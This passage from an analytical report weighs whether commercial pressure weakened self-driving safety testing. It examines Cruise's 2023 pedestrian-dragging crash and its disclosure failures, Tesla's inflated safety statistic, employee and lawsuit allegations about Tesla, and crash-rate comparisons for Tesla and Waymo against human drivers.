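Vogt's reason made sense for a test programme, where a safety driver can step in. It is harder to defend for a driverless taxi service, because passengers and other road users bear the risk while the software learns. Still, he did not give revenue as his reason, and closing some streets for a few weeks would have cost little revenue.

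City officials counted 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, about one every two days, and asked California to slow the expansion, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). In December 2022 NHTSA was investigating Cruise cars that braked hard or stopped in traffic. Two people familiar with the operation later told The New York Times that remote staff had to help each car every 2.5 to 5 miles. Such frequent help suggests that the software was further from driving by itself than a forecast of a million cars implied. It doesn't prove that the cars were dangerous, since a worker may only be suggesting a route.

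### Children and holes in the road

In November 2023, a month after the crash, The Intercept published internal safety documents that described Cruise's cars as having trouble recognising children in some situations and trouble with large holes in the road. One document warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children", according to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*. The Intercept reported that Cruise had known about the problem and kept the cars on the road.

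Cruise replied that its cars did treat children as a special category of pedestrian, because children are unpredictable. The company said its cars had never hit a child on the road, and that it had reduced the risk since estimating it at one potential collision every 300 million miles.

The cars had driven only about five million miles in total, so at the estimated rate there was roughly a one-in-sixty chance that any of them would have hit a child by then. The fact that none had done so therefore did little to support the estimate. Whether the risk was acceptable also depends on how often human drivers hit children on the same streets, which Cruise did not say in its reply.

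The growth plan makes the estimate look more serious. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a fleet of 400 would have one such collision about every 20 years, and a fleet of a million would have one every three days. Cruise could reasonably run a few hundred cars while it worked on the problem, provided that it had measured the risk and would not expand the fleet faster than it fixed the fault. The published documents do not show whether anyone at Cruise made the size of the fleet depend on progress in fixing it.

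### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a woman walked into a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her without braking. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why its car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with California's Public Utilities Commission, attached to a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Cruise blacked out many passages, but the timeline is clear.

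| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.3 before | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| 0.25 before | The software begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops for less than a tenth of a second |
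| 1.83 after | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph with her underneath |
| 5.8 after | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | It comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted as soon as the Nissan did, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on.

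The robotaxi drove on because its software misidentified where the car had hit her. The software located collisions by checking where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. She was lying face down, and the laser sensors used for this check detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the crash as a side collision. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over, out of the way of traffic.

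The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software searched for a place to stop. It briefly detected the woman's legs under the car but did not recognise them, and it never registered that a person was there. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, a sign of a mechanical fault.

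### Whether better testing would have caught the fault

Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and the exact sequence was rare. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A tester could hardly have anticipated every detail.

But a simpler test might have exposed the same fault, such as having the car hit a dummy low on the ground in front of it and checking whether the car stayed still. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. By November 2, Cruise had a software update that would have kept the car still. The quick repair suggests that the fault was not very difficult to fix once somebody had found it.

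No public evidence shows that Cruise had planned such a test and dropped it to save time. Cruise's safety processes were outside the scope of both investigations, so neither looked for such evidence.

The crash also happened in San Francisco, where Cruise had spent years preparing, and not in one of its 90-day cities, which makes a rushed launch a less likely cause. If the expansion contributed, it probably did so by putting more cars on the road. Cruise ran at most about 70 driverless cars at a time in San Francisco in September 2022 and had about 200 there a year later, so it would encounter rare faults nearly three times as often even with equally good testing.

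### The decision to keep driving

On the afternoon after the crash, safety staff and engineers told Cruise's senior leaders that the car had dragged the woman, and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix to help the cars detect people very close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify a grounding, given the cars' overall safety record. The driverless cars stayed on the road for another three weeks, until Cruise suspended its service two days after losing its California permit.

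Quinn Emanuel learned from documents and interviews that employees had raised a specific danger and that executives had chosen to keep the cars on the road. Those sources make its account better evidence than most accounts of Cruise's decisions. Stopping 400 cars would be costly for any company, and Cruise was expanding at the time. But the executives gave the safety record as their reason for continuing, and nobody has published a message in which they mention revenue or a launch date.

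Cruise might have kept its cars on the road even without a growth plan. A crash like this one may not happen again for many millions of miles, and Vogt believed that the cars were saving lives. But Cruise needed only a month to produce the repair, and grounding 200 cars for that long would have had little effect on road deaths in the city.

### What Cruise told regulators and the public

Cruise's failures of disclosure are much better documented than any failure of testing. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day.

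Cruise's leaders had been trying to correct early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. At 6:45 a.m. they discussed the dragging and decided not to add it to the company's public statement. The communications team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and showed them a video that ended before the dragging.

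In the meetings with regulators, employees played the full video, or tried to, and waited for questions. A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of those meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The California Department of Motor Vehicles got its own copy only ten days later, according to Michigan Public (2023). Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, after its leaders had given a paralegal most of the responsibility for such filings.

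On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Hours earlier Barra had told investors that Cruise had a "tremendous opportunity to grow".

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. Commercial pressure may have played a part. Quinn Emanuel noted that the bad press came when Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, and one executive wrote that "we are under siege". Such pressure would have affected what Cruise said after a crash rather than its earlier testing.

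Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise. The law firm's report quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but did not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm described Cruise as operating "largely" independently of GM, but it also found that Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report to NHTSA at GM's urging, the one documented case of GM stepping in.

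Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. It had also offered to pay California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500, up from an earlier offer of $75,000. *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* (Liedtke, 2023) had reported a possible fine of $1.5 million in the California case.

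The three payments total about $2.1 million, roughly what GM had been spending on Cruise every eight hours. Cruise paid more to the injured woman, in a settlement Mathews put at $8 million to $12 million. Losing the permit and the right to carry passengers hurt Cruise far more than the settlement or the three payments. Those three payments were all for what Cruise had failed to tell officials, so they do not show that its testing was poor.

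### The slow restart

Vogt resigned in November 2023. Cruise dismissed nine people, including senior leaders, and laid off almost a quarter of its staff. The executives who took over said they were in no rush to return to the road, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). Cruise resumed testing in Phoenix in May 2024, with safety drivers.

Some of the changes directly addressed the pressures that critics describe. Steve Kenner told Mathews that as the new chief safety officer he could veto any step in the rollout, even sending out cars with human drivers. Cruise also began paying employees only in cash, so testers no longer received new shares that a launch might make more valuable. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and made clear that the pace would be slower.

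GM controlled Cruise's board, so it could have made these changes before the crash. It made them quickly afterwards, which shows that a parent company can slow down a self-driving unit when it wants to. This also undermines the idea that Cruise was too independent for GM to affect its pace.

But GM's new patience ended on December 10, 2024, when it announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to build the business and the growing competition. By then GM had spent more than $10 billion, and Cruise had been testing carefully for seven months while Waymo expanded. A manager at another company could conclude that a parent company will fund careful testing only while it still expects to win.

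GM moved Cruise's technology into its own cars, roughly what Barra had wanted in 2021. It already sold a driver assistance system called Super Cruise. In October 2025 it announced plans to offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting on motorways with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. The person in the driver's seat will be able to look away while the software drives, but must be ready to take over when the car signals.

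GM has therefore again announced a date years before anyone can know whether the system will be ready. Missing this date would hurt GM less than missing the $50 billion target, because it can keep selling Cadillacs without the feature if the testers need another year.

### Which of the four links hold

There is good evidence that Cruise was under pressure to expand quickly. GM gave investors a revenue forecast that Cruise could meet only by expanding very fast, and Vogt publicly repeated a shorter-term version of it. Unnamed sources also described an internal target and employees who felt watched by GM, which is consistent with such pressure. GM's growth plan probably helped set the pace of launch, along with Vogt's own ambitions and the race with Waymo, but nobody outside the company can say how fast Cruise would have expanded without the plan.

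Whether the pressure changed any decision about testing is much less certain. The anonymous letter and the claim about late-night decisions are only weak evidence that it did. The two best-described decisions, to stay on streets with bus lanes and to keep driving after the crash, were incautious, but the executives gave reasons other than money for both.

It is unknown whether Cruise's testing became weaker. Former employees contradict one another, and the investigators Cruise hired did not examine its safety processes. The documents about children show that Cruise kept operating with a known weakness, but not that it had lowered its standards since an earlier release.

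The harm is not disputed, and Exponent traced the dragging to specific errors in the software and the map. Nobody has traced those errors to a test that Cruise skipped or cut short. GM's own discussions of Cruise's targets in 2022 and 2023 would be the best place to look for a connection, but Quinn Emanuel, which had GM as a client, published none of them.

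## Tesla: whether promises to investors outran the safety evidence

General Motors gave up on robotaxis and kept selling cars. Tesla also sells cars, but its share price depends much more on the prospect that they will drive themselves. In June 2022 Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that the software would determine whether Tesla was "worth a lot of money" or "worth basically zero", according to Fortune (2023). Musk announces launch dates in public, so anyone can compare them with what Tesla delivered, but it is much harder to find out whether the dates changed how Tesla tested the software.

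### What self-driving is worth to Tesla and to Musk

The stock market valued Tesla at $1.6 trillion in May 2026, when Reuters published an investigation into the company's safety claims. Reuters called putting self-driving cars on the road at scale a central promise behind that value, in a version of the article reprinted by Carrier Management. In January, Musk had told investors that Tesla was "moving into a future that is based on autonomy". He expected the company to eventually build more Cybercabs, its two-door robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, than all its other vehicles combined, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

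Musk's pay depends on the same plan. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock. Its targets include 1 million robotaxis in operation and 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Despite its name, the FSD that Tesla sells to private owners is a driver assistance system, and the owner has to watch the road. At $99 a month, 10 million subscriptions would bring in almost $12 billion a year.

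Tesla uses safety claims to sell those subscriptions. In July 2025 its finance chief told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. The board's chair repeated the figure at the meeting where shareholders approved Musk's award. A lower figure might have put off customers and worried shareholders.

The pay award gives Musk a reason to want a huge fleet, but it is weaker evidence of pressure to meet a particular date, since the deadlines come from his own promises. The award also gives him a reason to be careful, because Tesla is unlikely to reach a million robotaxis if they keep hitting people.

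### What Musk promised and what Tesla delivered

Every year for a decade, Musk has promised investors fully autonomous cars, according to Reuters. His promises since January 2025 are specific enough to check.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| January 2025: robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June | Tesla launched on time, with about a dozen cars and an employee in each |
| 2025: 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year | Texas had 42 Tesla robotaxis on its register in June 2026 |
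| July 2025: service for half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla announced its next two Texas cities, Dallas and Houston, in April 2026 |
| November 2025: owners may text while FSD drives, perhaps within "the next month or two" | Tesla still did not allow it six months later |
| January 2026: a fleet of 500 that doubles every month | The fleet had about 1,300 cars in December 2026 |

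*奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, is the source for both the Texas registrations and the target of 500 cars in Austin. According to Reuters, the starting figure of 500 in January 2026 was false. Musk was counting cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's permit required a human driver.

A fleet of 500 that doubled every month from January would have reached 16,000 by June and about a million by the end of December, enough to meet the target in Musk's pay award. In June, Tesla had about 20 cars running without an employee inside.

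The fleet then grew from 42 cars to 1,300 in six months. That is about five doublings, so Musk's forecast of monthly doubling was close for the second half of 2026. The two counts are only roughly comparable, because the first covers Texas and the second comes from a website that relies partly on crowd-sourced sightings.

Tesla began removing its employees from the cars on January 22, 2026, but Reuters still saw some in the front passenger seat that spring. By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The first Cybercabs started carrying paying passengers there on September 3.

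At the Cybercab launch, Tesla said its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that Tesla did not explain whether that total includes miles driven with an employee on board or before the service opened.

Musk kept his promise to launch in Austin by starting small, much as Cruise did when it had 90 days to launch in Phoenix. He missed his dates for expanding the service, for letting owners text while driving, and, earlier, for fully autonomous cars. He forecast poorly, but if he had been ordering unsafe launches to protect his reputation, he would probably have missed fewer dates.

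### How customers and employees test the software

Most of Tesla's road testing happens in its customers' cars. Owners drive with FSD switched on and correct its mistakes, while Tesla collects video from each car's eight exterior cameras. Employees called data labelers watch selected clips, mark the good and bad driving, and pass problems to engineers, who use the clips to train the next version.

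Customers had driven more than 12 billion miles this way by July 2026, according to *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* (Kenney, 2026). No company could pay safety drivers to cover that distance. The main benefit is finding rare problems. A problem that occurs once every 10 million miles would turn up about 1,200 times in Tesla's data, but only 20 times in the 200 million miles Waymo had driven by August.

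Tesla's total mileage exceeds the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to show that a car has 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. But a driver was watching throughout, and the miles cover many versions of the software. Tesla's data also show that people use FSD mostly on highways. Owners can switch it off when a junction looks difficult, so the total may include relatively few of the situations that testers most need to see.

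Finding faults is also easier than proving they are gone. Two large screens in Tesla's Utah labeling office showed how far FSD drove between interventions, and a former employee told Reuters that the distance "would go up and down like the stock market". Each update improved some behaviour and made some worse.

Tesla's customers are also unreliable testers. The company does not choose them or control how tired they are, and other people on the road have not agreed to take part. Uber's safety driver watched television despite being a trained employee. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla "almost" felt comfortable letting people text and drive, which is unlikely to have encouraged owners to watch the road.

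Tesla employs test drivers too. Some belonged to a "Rodeo Team" that deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and took over at the last possible moment, according to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, citing a 2024 Business Insider story. Intervening late shows engineers more of what the software would have done by itself, but it leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash, with other road users nearby.

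### What former employees told Reuters

For the May 2026 investigation, Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters interviewed nine former data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. Seven of the labelers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. They described cars that failed to stop for school buses, got in the way of emergency vehicles or hit animals without braking. Two recalled clips from 2025 in which Teslas nearly hit children.

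Labelers are better placed than most people to know how the software fails, but not how often, because managers assign their clips. A team that works on school buses will see many mistakes with school buses. Reuters did not see the videos, and nine people are a small sample of a workforce that had about 300 members in Utah alone. Still, they agree with one another, which makes them more convincing than the single anonymous letter about Cruise.

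Tesla's preparation for an October 2024 event provides more specific evidence about deadlines. Musk presented about 20 Cybercabs to an invited crowd at the Warner Bros. film studio near Los Angeles. For weeks beforehand, staff tested the prototypes on the planned route from 6 p.m. until dawn every night. Labelers then spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and painted lines on the video to avoid embarrassment at the event.

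Tesla prepared for the Austin launch in a similar way. It filmed the streets of a small zone for months, and labelers trained the software on problems it would encounter there, such as picking up passengers. The Utah staff doubled in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly, according to three former employees. Meanwhile, Musk was telling investors that the software did not need detailed local maps.

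Four former employees said this work made the technology look more capable than it was. Their account supports Missy Cummings's complaint that companies put on demonstrations instead of testing rigorously. But the people of Austin were probably safer because Tesla had prepared the software for their streets, and Waymo also maps a city before it launches there. The preparation misled investors who thought the same cars could drive anywhere, and it may have taken labelers away from faults in the software customers were using. Nobody told Reuters that Tesla had cancelled a safety test to meet the deadline.

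Bad publicity also seems to have influenced the work. Four former employees said managers often started projects after a news report or social media post. In one case, a passenger's watch had reflected sunlight into a camera and shut FSD down. A company should fix a fault like that, but taking its priorities from social media may delay work on less visible faults. Five labelers said FSD often broke speed limits and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority.

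### How Tesla overstated its safety about threefold

For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders claimed that cars using FSD were ten times safer than human drivers. To get that figure, Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag went off, but for the rest of the country it used federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

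Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that in a billion miles American drivers have 1,500 crashes that need a tow truck and 500 that set off an airbag, while Teslas have 150 that set off an airbag. Tesla's method gives

1,500 / 150 = 10 times safer

whereas comparing airbag crashes with airbag crashes gives

500 / 150 ≈ 3.3 times safer

By this method, any carmaker's fleet with the same rate of airbag crashes as the average driver would appear three times safer. The federal data that Tesla used also included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have compared airbag crashes for both groups. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, made that comparison for Reuters and found that the Teslas went about three times as far between crashes, not ten. Two other researchers checked his work.

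Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because other choices also favour Tesla:

- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at the time or had switched off within the previous five seconds. NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If the software drifts out of its lane, the driver grabs the wheel and the car hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out.
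- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised this problem in a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published.
- The national figures describe people driving by themselves, while Tesla's describe people and software driving together.

Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters said it amounted to misleading marketing. In November 2025 Tesla improved the method by excluding miles driven with Autopilot, its older system for highways, where crashes are rarer. The claim fell to seven times safer, or about 85% fewer crashes. But Tesla kept the mismatch between airbags and tow trucks. If the mismatch still inflates the result threefold, the corrected figure is about 2.3 times safer, or 57% fewer crashes, before correcting for any of the other problems.

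A company can publish a misleading statistic and still test its software well, and Tesla's engineers may use better figures internally. But the distinction between misleading claims and weak testing matters less at Tesla than at most companies, because the customers who read the claims also supervise the software. An owner who believes that FSD is ten times safer than a human has less reason to watch it closely, which makes the road testing more dangerous.

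### The lawsuit over Houston's test fleet

In July 2026 the press reported on a lawsuit by Javier Medrano, a former manager of Tesla's safety drivers in Houston. According to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, he alleges that he had to supervise 38 drivers around the clock, although Tesla's Autopilot director had set a norm of 15 per manager. His duties included checking video of their driving, riding along with them and handling incidents.

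Medrano says he raised the staffing problem in February 2025 and later sent what he called "officially my S.O.S signal". The director allegedly replied that he didn't get the impression Medrano was drowning. At 2:05 a.m. on March 30, a test car was in a collision, and the safety driver's call reached Medrano. He says he was so exhausted that he handled the call while asleep and gave her unsafe advice. He also says she stayed at the scene for an hour, where an apparently impaired stranger approached her.

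The next day the manager told the personnel department that he could not remember the call. He also complained in writing that the understaffing seemed to violate Tesla's ethics code, under which safety should not be sacrificed for production. Tesla dismissed him on May 1. It then promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more team leaders, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*.

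These allegations come from one man, Medrano, and no court has ruled on them. He filed the complaint himself, is seeking reinstatement and back pay, and now works for a competitor. CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026), which is not sympathetic to Tesla, found parts of his story bizarre. Reports also disagree about the collision. Electrek wrote that the test car hit a member of the public, whereas Kenney wrote that another vehicle sideswiped the car.

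Medrano's central claim should be easy to check, though, because Tesla must have rosters showing how many people he supervised. If he is right, Houston had much the same weakness as Uber's operation in Tempe, where supervisors seldom watched the recordings of their drivers. He complained in the months before the Austin launch, but he blames a refusal to hire, and none of the passages reporters quoted mentions a launch date, so Tesla may simply have wanted to save money.

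### The investigation into the Cybercab

NHTSA opened an investigation on the day the Cybercab entered service. Tesla had itself certified that the car met every federal safety standard that applied to it. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to examine the data behind that certification for an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It will look in particular at how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to a car with no brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors.

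Tesla had a commercial reason to choose this route. A company whose car does not meet the standards can ask for an exemption, but the law then limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. At that rate, Tesla would need 400 years to build the million robotaxis in Musk's pay award. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Amazon's Zoox also certified its own robotaxi in 2022, spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA, and then applied for an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026.

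NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the agency supported automated vehicles but had to make sure that companies followed the law. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency is rewriting several of the standards in question and that the old ones apply until it finishes. Tesla could have waited for the new rules before certifying the Cybercab.

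The investigation may show that Tesla interpreted the law too hastily. It will probably show less about road testing, since the standards mostly cover equipment.

### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in their first eight months, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). An employee was on board for nearly all of that driving. Using an estimate of 800,000 miles driven, Fortune (2026) concluded that the robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the benchmark.

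The best recent tally is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter whose author is a persistent critic of Tesla. It lists 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, based on the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. In 24 of them, no employee was in the car. Those 24 crashes came at a rate of three a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

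Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles. For the driverless robotaxis, its own figures suggest the opposite when set beside Tesla's July mileage.

| Period | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight months, mostly with employees on board | 14 | About 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Driverless, to late July 2026 | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| Driverless, from then through September 2026 | 15 | About 1.6 million | 107,000 |

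The driverless cars went more than twice as far between crashes in late summer as they had before. The numbers are small, so chance may explain part of the improvement, and the July mileage stops about a week before the crash count does. But these figures do not support the claim that the robotaxis became more dangerous as Tesla added cars.

The comparison with human drivers is also too harsh, because companies have to report contacts that most motorists would never mention. The eight Cybercab crashes, four of which happened with a human supervising, include one in which the car hit a pothole at 5 mph, and one of Tesla's reports describes touching an SUV at 0.4 mph (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). In other cases, someone else ran into the Tesla.

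Injuries are a fairer comparison, but there have been too few to settle the question. Motorhead lists one driverless crash that hurt someone in nearly 2 million miles. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about 1.5 injuries over that distance. By RAND's method, showing that the cars were no worse than human drivers would have taken 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Five of the 43 crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of these, the software had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla's robotaxis therefore depend partly on remote driving, which needs its own safety validation.

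Customers' cars have a much more serious record because there are so many of them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which federal filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, though that does not prove that the software caused them. In June, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. Her family sued, alleging that the car was driving itself, but Tesla's head of AI said that the driver had overridden the system (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026).

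Outsiders often cannot judge such disputes. Senator Markey's office complained that Tesla was the only company that routinely blacked out the details of its crash reports as confidential. NHTSA also does not require companies to report their mileage, so every crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis relies on mileage that the company announced or someone estimated.

### The evidence in Tesla's favour

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions or comment publicly on Medrano's allegations. It mainly answers critics by citing its safety record. In July 2026 its head of AI told investors that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of that month, companies had reported nine crashes of driverless Tesla robotaxis to NHTSA, so the claim depends on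 what counts as notable.

Tesla's conduct in Austin is a better defence. Musk had promised a launch in June 2025, and a reckless company could have met that date without employees in the cars. Tesla put an employee in every car, had others watching remotely, and kept to a small zone that it had studied for months. It waited seven months before removing the first employees and apparently more than a year before removing the last. For a time it also closed the Cybercab service at 11 p.m., when the cameras would have had more trouble seeing.

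The fleet's slow growth supports the same conclusion. Musk had strong financial reasons to have 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, and Tesla could build them, but Texas had only 42 on its register the following June. According to 刘, Musk said Tesla was waiting for version 15 of FSD before expanding further. 刘 thought this caution might reflect the cars' safety record. Musk also told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics before letting owners text at the wheel, and six months later it still did not allow this.

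Tesla's delay is some of the better evidence that a company under pressure can hold back. The evidence would be stronger if Tesla published the test results that led it to wait, or those that led it to expand so quickly afterwards. The old software may have been unsafe, or it may just have got stuck too often to justify expanding the service. The cars that Reuters tried in Dallas were hard to find and left a passenger 15 minutes' walk from his destination, which suggests that Tesla also had reasons other than safety to delay.

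### How far the evidence goes

Musk's promises outran the safety evidence. When he forecast a service for half the US population, Tesla had been running about a dozen supervised cars for a month, and the statistic its leaders cited was about three times too high.

The commercial pressure is also well established, since Musk set public dates for a technology on which Tesla's share price and his own pay depended. There is fairly good evidence that the dates changed what testers did. Several former employees independently described labelers working towards the Cybercab event and the Austin launch. However, they described extra work on a chosen route or zone, and nobody has produced evidence that Tesla decided to drop a test or lower a standard.

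It has not been established whether testing became weaker. Medrano's allegations would be important evidence if a court accepted them, but they concern one city, and the alleged conduct may have been meant more to save money than to meet a deadline. Tesla's inflated figures may have made customers less attentive, though nobody has measured the effect.

People have died in Teslas that were using driver assistance, and robotaxi crashes have injured a few others. Investigators have not traced any of these crashes to a test that Tesla skipped or shortened to meet one of Musk's deadlines.

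## Waymo, Aurora and Hyundai: whether companies under commercial pressure hold back

Tesla kept its robotaxi fleet small for a year while Musk promised a large one, but it has not published the tests that might explain why. Waymo, Aurora and Hyundai have also missed their own dates or targets, and there is more evidence about their reasons.

### Waymo's slow start

Waymo has made rash promises too. It said it would open a driverless taxi service in Arizona by the end of 2018. It also said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet within about two years, enough for a million trips a day. The service opened that December with safety drivers in the cars, and Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. It met its launch date by offering a less ambitious service, as Tesla later did in Austin, and it dropped the fleet target.

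After Phoenix, Waymo added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It drove very little in each city at first. In San Francisco, its driverless cars covered 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

Alphabet could afford to wait, and it funded the whole project for eleven years before Waymo took outside investment in 2020. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. At that valuation, testing that lowers the chance of a ruinous crash by one percentage point is worth $1.26 billion, so few competitors have such a strong financial reason to be careful. But investors who pay that price also expect growth, and Waymo has provided it. Its cars had driven a total of about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and 271 million by June 2026. Waymo's years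 of testing with safety drivers are therefore good evidence that it was cautious in 2018, but weaker evidence that it still is in 2026.

Waymo has published its release criteria but not the targets, so outsiders have to judge the process mostly by how the cars behave afterwards.

### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers. The version with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its percentages and differences imply these totals:

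| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's researchers compare the crash reports that the company must send to NHTSA, regardless of fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities. They leave out freeways and adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Unlike Tesla, they compare their cars' airbag crashes with human drivers' airbag crashes.

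The most debatable step is an allowance for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to make up for them, to 3.77 per million miles. Without that adjustment the human rate would be

3.77 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.56

Waymo's rate is 0.67, which would still be 74% lower. The researchers make no such adjustment for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

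Junctions account for the largest share of Waymo's advantage, though less than half. Waymo had 15 injury crashes there, where human drivers would have had about 404. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

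The most useful outside check came from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They read the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

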